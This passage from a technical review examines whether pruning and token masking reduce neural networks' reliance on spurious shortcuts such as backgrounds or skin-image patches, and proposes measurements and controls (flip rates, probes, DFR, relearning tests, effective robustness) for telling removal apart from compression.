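*When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (Zawish and Davy, 2026) tests CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, on known shortcuts after compression, but the compression removes image tokens rather than weights. CLIP divides each image into patches and turns each patch into a token. The method blanks out what it classifies as background and drops half the tokens.

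In relative terms, worst-group accuracy rose by 25.6% on Waterbirds and 82.5% on UrbanCars, where the background is a shortcut for the type of car, but fell by 39.7% on MetaShift and 70.0% on ImageNet-9, a test with altered backgrounds. Average accuracy over the eight datasets dropped from 79.9% to 48.2%. Since every weight stays in place, an improvement means the background was no longer available to the model, not that the model had stopped relying on it.

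One of Zawish and Davy's findings suggests a risk for any method that keeps whatever looks most relevant. On Waterbirds, CLIP rated background patches as closer to the description "a photo of a bird" than the patches showing the bird. Keeping the patches that best matched the text reduced worst-group accuracy by 36.7% on average across the datasets. A calibration set full of waterbirds on water could similarly make weights that detect water look important, though the study did not involve pruning weights.

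The table sorts the studies of weight, neuron and layer removal by what they measured.

| Study | Measurement | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Loss on four kinds of text | Unequal error |
| Wang and Bagci | Order in which tasks and facts fail | Unequal error |
| Tropeano and colleagues | Texts on which the majority prediction changes | Unequal error |
| Kolluri and colleagues | Word errors by group of speakers | Unequal error |
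| Huang and colleagues | Share of each side's opinions in a summary | One-sided output |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Answers to questions that invite a stereotype | Stereotyped output |
| Martra and colleagues | Direction of answers about demographic groups | Stereotyped output |
| *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons* | Accuracy on the benchmark used to choose the neurons | Overall accuracy |

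None of these eight studies measured the flip rate for a known spurious feature before and after pruning. The BBQ questions with evidence come closest, because a stereotype can point to one person while the passage points to another. The most direct evidence for language models comes from BERT on tests such as HANS, but those networks were much smaller, and most were trained further during or after pruning. Running HANS on a model before and after pruning with Wanda would require no retraining. Repeating the test after pruning with different calibration sets would show whether the contents of the set affect the model's reliance on word overlap.

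## How can one tell removal from compression?

A pruned network can do better on bias-conflicting images because it trained for longer or on better data, and its accuracy gap can shrink just because it became worse at everything. Five measurements, each made on both the pruned network and the dense network it came from, can separate these cases from removal.

| Step | Measurement | Mistake it prevents |
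|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy of every group on an unbiased test set | Overlooking a loss in a small group because the average held up |
| 2 | Flip rate when only the spurious feature changes, minus the flip rate for a harmless swap | Taking general damage for lower reliance |
| 3 | Probes for the core feature and the spurious feature | Assuming that a shortcut the network no longer uses has left its activations |
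| 4 | Worst-group accuracy after DFR | Crediting pruning with better features when it only changed their weighting |
| 5 | Flip rate during further training on biased data | Assuming that a shortcut will stay away once the network stops using it |

### Group accuracies and flip rates

Group accuracies are the easiest measurement, but they require a test set labeled with both the class and the spurious feature. Some methods predict a network's accuracy on new, unlabeled data, for instance from its confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares such methods, reports that they fail when the label and the spurious feature are strongly correlated. On groups of images without that correlation, five of the methods worked reasonably well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

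An invented example shows why group accuracies are not enough to tell removal from compression. In it, researchers test a network on each bird twice, once on a matching background and once on a conflicting one. With only two classes, the prediction changes exactly when the network is right on one background and wrong on the other.

| Network | Right on both | Right only when aligned | Right only when conflicting | Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy | Flip rate |
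|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Pruned A | 50% | 30% | 10% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Pruned B | 76% | 16% | 0% | 92% | 76% | 16% |

Network A's accuracy gap is half that of the dense network (20 points instead of 40), yet the background still changes its prediction for 40% of the birds. A classifies some birds correctly only when the background conflicts, and in the group averages these offset some of the birds it classifies correctly only when the background matches. Network B's gap is close to A's, at 16 points, but the background changes its predictions less than half as often.

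Other group-level measures have the same weakness. De Moura Matos and colleagues call a network biased if the spurious feature can be inferred better from its predictions than from the true labels. On an unbiased test set, predictions match the background 70% of the time for the dense network, 60% for A and 58% for B, so A looks almost as good as B by this measure.

The flip rate also needs a correction, because the editing itself can change predictions. Pasting a bird onto a new background can leave visible edges, and a damaged network may be so unstable that almost any change flips its prediction. A harmless swap, such as one forest for another, measures this effect. The table assumes that harmless swaps change no predictions. If they changed 20% of A's predictions and none of the dense network's, A's net flip rate would be 20% instead of 40%, because instability would account for half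 of its flips.

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) shows how large the correction can be. The researchers cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 82.3% when the new background came from a photograph of the same class and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Accuracy therefore fell by 19.9 points between the originals and the random backgrounds, but 13.9 of those points were lost even when the background still fitted the class. Only the remaining 6.0 points measure how much the network used the background to tell classes apart.

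A network can also have a low flip rate because it has stopped responding to anything. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) used four tests that would detect this. In one of their datasets, each CIFAR-10 photograph has a small added box whose position indicates the class. They tested networks on images with the box, without it, with the box in a random position, and with the box in the right position on a random photograph. In the last test, only the box indicates the class, so accuracy above chance must come from the shortcut. A network that has stopped using the box should score at chance on that test and still do well on the other three.

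### What probes add

Probes for the two features show whether pruning removed information or only changed how the network uses it. The probes should be trained and tested on balanced data, because otherwise a probe for the background can succeed by detecting the bird. Rane and colleagues' probe similarly picked up a correlation in its test images. A convenient way to probe the last hidden layer is to run DFR twice, once to predict the class and once to predict the spurious feature, as Izmailov and colleagues did.

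If the background probe falls to chance while the bird probe stays accurate, the pruned network no longer encodes the background in a form that a simple classifier can read, which is removal in the strongest sense. If both probes stay accurate but the flip rate falls, the network still encodes the background but relies on it less, which also counts as removal by the definition used here.

High attention to a shortcut is weak evidence of reliance. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 attention heads of a vision transformer and found one that, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays, focused on the text that hospitals stamp in the corner. When they painted over the text with the surrounding texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in those 123 images and barely changed in the others.

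Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the same head in a network fine-tuned to diagnose X-rays. This changed the predictions for 4.9% of the images in which the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three suspicious heads changed the predictions for 9.8% and 11.7% of the two groups, respectively. They concluded that other heads carry the same information, so tests of the output cannot detect the shortcut.

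The diagnoses may instead have depended very little on the text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had found the head in a network trained on ImageNet, which would not have taught the network to connect hospital text with disease. The head behaved the same after fine-tuning on X-rays in 121 of the 123 images, but this could also happen if the head hardly affected the diagnosis. Their painting test measured attention, not diagnoses. Step 2, painting over the text and counting how many diagnoses change, would distinguish the two explanations.

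Choosing heads by their effect on the output has worked better. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) reports that zeroing heads associated with particular properties weakened CLIP's link between birds and backgrounds. In *Debiasing CLIP* (2025), Yeo, Mao and colleagues automated the choice by looking for heads that, on bias-conflicting Waterbirds images, contributed more to the output when CLIP was wrong than when it was right. They replaced the output of these heads with its average over the dataset and strengthened the heads that helped identify the bird. In one large version of CLIP, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.5% to 74.6%.

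Applying the same changes to random heads did poorly, so the choice of heads mattered. Replacing the outputs alone also helped, but less than strengthening heads alone, so the gain from doing both doesn't measure the effect of removal.

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether CLIP could still name the background after they removed heads. Removing the heads they had selected reduced this ability much less than removing a different set, which seemed to encode the background itself. The selected heads apparently linked the background to the type of bird. Removing such a link can lower reliance on the background while leaving its encoding mostly intact. When they repeated the analysis for gender and occupation, the two sets were identical, so they could not separate the link from the encoding.

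### DFR on the dense and pruned networks

Using DFR to retrain the last layer of both networks on the same balanced data shows how well each can classify when that layer is not trained to favour the shortcut.

Izmailov and colleagues used this comparison to explain why group DRO helps. On Waterbirds, an ordinarily trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 90.6% for one trained with group DRO. After DFR, the ordinary network reached 91.1% and the group DRO network 90.0%. Group DRO's advantage therefore came from a better weighting of the features in the last layer, not from better features.

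If a pruned network's worst-group accuracy is 15 points higher than its dense parent's before DFR but the same after it, pruning changed how the network weighted its features, and the dense network could have reached the same accuracy with balanced data. If the pruned network does much worse than its parent after DFR, pruning probably destroyed core information. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after DFR. A pruned network that has lost ordinary accuracy should therefore also be compared with a smaller dense network of the same ordinary accuracy.

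DFR can underestimate how much information a network retains, because it uses only the last hidden layer. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports a test on photographs paired with handwritten digits that always agreed with the label in training. DFR raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, far below the 87.8% of a network trained without the shortcut. Yet the biased network could sort the photographs into broad categories, such as vehicles and animals, with 96.8% accuracy. Its last hidden layer apparently lacked some of the detail needed to tell similar classes apart. Probes on earlier layers could show whether that detail was still there.

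Results from Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, show that high worst-group accuracy after DFR can also mislead. They applied DFR to a ResNet-50 and averaged over five runs. On Waterbirds, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 72.9% to 92.6%, and the gap between water and land backgrounds shrank from 24 points to under 3, as one would expect if the network mostly stopped using the background. The pattern was different on the ISIC skin images, where the shortcut is a coloured patch beside benign lesions.

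| Group | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Before DFR, accuracy on malignant lesions was nearly the same with and without a patch, so the patch was probably not the main cause of the errors. A more likely cause is that only 12% of the training images were malignant. Retraining on balanced data made the network more likely to classify lesions as malignant, which would explain why accuracy fell so much on benign lesions without a patch. Most of the improvement in the worst group may therefore have come from balancing the classes.

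After DFR, the network scored 13 to 18 points higher on images with patches than on images without them, in both classes. A network that ignored the patches should do about equally well with or without them, if the images are otherwise similar. The benign images with patches may be easier, since they come from a separate study of children's moles. But the malignant images had patches only because the researchers pasted them on, both in the test set and in the data used for DFR, so the new last layer may have learned to recognise pasted patches as a sign of cancer. Pasting patches onto benign images as well would test this.

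### Does the shortcut come back?

Pruning can make an output less likely without deleting the information behind it. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to prune half the weights of an 8-billion-weight language model, then retested it on questions it had answered correctly both with and without a list of options. For 39% of these questions in Swahili, and 12% in English, the pruned model could no longer produce the answer on its own but still picked it from the list. In such cases, across languages, the first piece of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's candidates instead of first.

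A shortcut could persist in the same way but be too weak to change the predicted class. Recording how far the scores move in the swap test, as well as how many predictions flip, would help detect this.

Further training is a stronger test. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, to find names in text, then removed the half of its neurons that responded most strongly to place names. F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, but rose to 0.915 after two passes of retraining. The concept had largely moved to earlier layers, often to neurons that had already responded to similar words.

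A large drop in performance does not show that the removed neurons were specific to a concept, so such results need a comparison with random removal. In Lo and colleagues' control on DistilGPT2, another small model, removing the same number of neurons at random did more damage than removing the place-name neurons. F1 fell from 0.443 to 0.219 and recovered more slowly.

Recognising place names improved performance on the retraining data, just as recognising the background does on biased bird photographs. Any network trained on such photographs would start to learn the background, so if a pruned network's reliance on it returns during retraining, that doesn't prove the network had kept it. The speed of the return is the relevant evidence.

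Two other networks show whether the pruned network relearns the shortcut quickly or slowly: the dense network after DFR, which still encodes the background but relies on it less, and a network of the same size trained only on balanced data. Suppose the DFR network's flip rate reaches 30% after one pass through the biased data, and the balanced network's after ten. If the pruned network also takes one pass, pruning only suppressed the shortcut. If it takes about ten, little of the shortcut was left. All three networks should use the same learning rate and data order.

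### Controls

In the invented example, pruned network B raised accuracy on conflicting images from 60% to 76%. If B was also fine-tuned on data in which these images counted for more, that fine-tuning could explain the gain, so the dense network needs the same fine-tuning as a control. If the control also reaches 76%, the data accounts for the whole gain and pruning only made the network smaller. If it reaches 64%, the data accounts for 4 of the 16 points and pruning for the other 12.

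The dense control also needs as many training updates as the mask search and fine-tuning combined, because mask search is a form of training. It needs the same learning-rate schedule too, since a large learning rate can reduce reliance on the shortcut by itself. A weak control would make pruning look better than it is. Lubana and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning can leave a network relying on a shortcut, even when the fine-tuning data doesn't contain it.

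Comparing the real mask with a random one separates the effect of which weights are removed from the effect of how many. The random mask should remove the same share of weights from each layer, and both networks should get the same fine-tuning. If the randomly pruned network also reaches 64%, the choice of weights accounts for the whole 12-point gain. If it reaches 72%, 8 of those points came from having fewer weights and 4 from the choice.

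Comparing the pruned network with a smaller dense network of the same ordinary accuracy tests whether pruning does anything that training a small network would not. This comparison is especially useful when worst-group accuracy falls. If both networks are 10 points less accurate than the original on the minority group, but neither has a higher flip rate, limited capacity explains the drop better than greater reliance on the shortcut does.

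These comparisons all need several random seeds, starting from the training of the dense network. In Le and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on malignant lesions with patches before DFR had a standard deviation of 5.2 points over five runs. With that much variation and five runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 3.3 points. A 12-point advantage would be convincing, but a 4-point one could easily be chance. Each pruned network should be compared with its own dense parent to remove some of this variation.

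### Effective robustness

Networks with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better on shifted data too, so general skill can be mistaken for robustness when networks are compared only by their accuracy on shifted data. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model that scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

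They defined effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy),

where β is the accuracy under shift that one would expect from a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. To estimate β, they fitted a trend to 78 standard ImageNet models. On a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set, ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly.

A model can have a positive ρ even if the change made to it lowered its accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also defined relative robustness, τ, as accuracy under shift after the change minus accuracy under shift before it. In a test on video frames, models trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to images had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average τ of −8.5 points. These ResNet-50s did better on the frames than their ordinary accuracy would predict, but worse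 than the models without that training.

For pruning, β should come from dense networks of different sizes trained on the same data. The networks and expected values in the next table are invented. Ordinary accuracy there is accuracy on data in which 95% of the images are aligned, and shifted accuracy is accuracy on the unbiased test set.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Unbiased accuracy | Expected from dense networks | ρ, points | τ, points |
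|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 98% | 80% | 80% | 0 | – |
| Pruned A | 79% | 70% | 65% | +5 | −10 |
| Pruned B | 91% | 84% | 75% | +9 | +4 |

Network A has positive effective robustness (ρ) although its flip rate never fell, so ρ cannot replace the swap test. Its negative τ does show that pruning made it worse on unbiased images. Network B improved on both measures.

The method works only if dense networks follow a clear trend. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that some distribution shifts have no linear trend, and *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that ordinary and shifted accuracy can move in opposite directions. That could easily happen with a shortcut, because relying on the background raises accuracy on ordinary images and lowers it on conflicting ones. A study should therefore plot the accuracies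 of its dense networks before fitting a line.

Differences in training data also distort ρ. When the 2023 paper compared models using several ordinary test sets at once, CLIP's apparent advantage in effective robustness disappeared. If researchers use balanced data to choose a mask, the dense networks that set the trend should be trained on that data too.

### The neuron spurious score

Accuracy and flip rates describe a network's output. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le and colleagues looked inside the network with a neuron spurious score, which measures how much of a neuron's response falls on the shortcut. For one image, let *R* be the region that the neuron responds to in a heatmap and *P* the region that the spurious feature covers. The score is

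*s* = area of (*R* ∩ *P*) / area of *R*,

averaged over images. If a neuron responds to a region of 200 pixels and 80 of them lie on a coloured patch, the score for that image is 0.40. A neuron that responds only to the lesion scores 0, and one that responds only to the patch scores 1.

The score can distinguish two networks with the same worst-group accuracy. DFR retrains only the last layer, so it leaves the score of each earlier neuron unchanged. If a pruned and fine-tuned network matched DFR's worst-group accuracy but its remaining neurons had much lower scores, it would encode the patch less, not just use it less. Fine-tuning alone could also lower the scores, so the dense network would need the same fine-tuning and scoring as a control.

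The score is only as accurate as the heatmap, and it requires an outline of the spurious feature, which rules out shortcuts such as gender or noise spread over the whole image. It also depends on the size of the feature. A neuron that responds evenly to the whole image scores 0.20 if the shortcut is a patch covering a fifth of it, but 0.80 if the shortcut is a background covering four fifths. Scores can therefore be compared only on the same images.

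Nor does the score show what the later layers do with a neuron's output, so it cannot stand in for the flip rate.

### When one neuron encodes both features

Le and colleagues found that networks only partly separate spurious features from other features. Deleting the parts of a network that encode a coloured patch could therefore also delete information about the lesion.

Their 2023 study suggests how this could happen. They found some neurons that responded only to the patch, some only to the lesion, and some to both. A mixed neuron responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. DFR set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds. It dropped the neurons that responded only to the patch but kept some of the mixed ones. Deleting a mixed neuron would lose information about the lesion, but as long as it remains, the patch can still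 affect the network's output.

Le and colleagues analysed convolutional networks and vision transformers, and found that the degree of separation varied between architectures. A method that deletes whole neurons may therefore work better in some architectures than in others, and a result from a ResNet may not carry over to a transformer.

Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even if the shortcut is perfectly separate from the core features. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives a small example. The correct answer is 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are core features, and the shortcut is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* is 1 and the answer is 2.

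Without the shortcut, the model with the smallest weights that fits this example predicts 2*z*₁ and ignores *z*₂. With the shortcut, it predicts *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂. Suppose α = 1.5 and a new example has *z*₁ = 0 and *z*₂ = 1, so the correct answer is 2. The model with the shortcut predicts 1.5, and the model without it predicts 0. The shortcut helps here because it carries information about *z*₂, a core feature that never varied in the training data. If α were −1.5, the shortcut would make the prediction worse.

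In Khani and Liang's experiments on CelebA and toxic comments, removing the shortcut lowered average accuracy and affected some groups much more than others. Removing hair colour from a lipstick classifier also made its predictions more sensitive to earrings, another shortcut. The swap test should therefore cover every known shortcut, not only the one researchers tried to remove. A modest loss of accuracy is compatible with removal if the network still recognises the core feature when the spurious feature is absent or random.

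The table below gives the conclusion for each pattern of results. "Flip rate" means the rate after subtracting harmless swaps, and every change is relative to the dense parent.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Flip rate falls, core performance holds, and neither the dense control nor the random mask matches the result | Choosing which weights to remove reduced reliance |
| Flip rate falls equally in the dense control | The data or extra training reduced reliance, and pruning only compressed the network |
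| Flip rate falls less in the dense control, but equally with a random mask | The smaller size reduced reliance, whichever weights were removed |
| Flip rate falls, but accuracy falls in every group and DFR cannot restore it | The network lost core information, so this is damage rather than removal |
| Flip rate and group accuracies stay about the same | Plain compression |
| The accuracy gap shrinks but the flip rate does not | Compression with general damage, as in network A |
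| Minority accuracy falls, the flip rate stays level, and a smaller dense network shows the same loss | Amplified error from lost capacity, without greater reliance |
| Flip rate rises | Greater reliance on the shortcut |
| Flip rate falls, but returns as quickly as it does after DFR | The network stopped using the shortcut but kept it within easy reach |
| Flip rate falls for one shortcut and rises for another | The network exchanged one shortcut for another |
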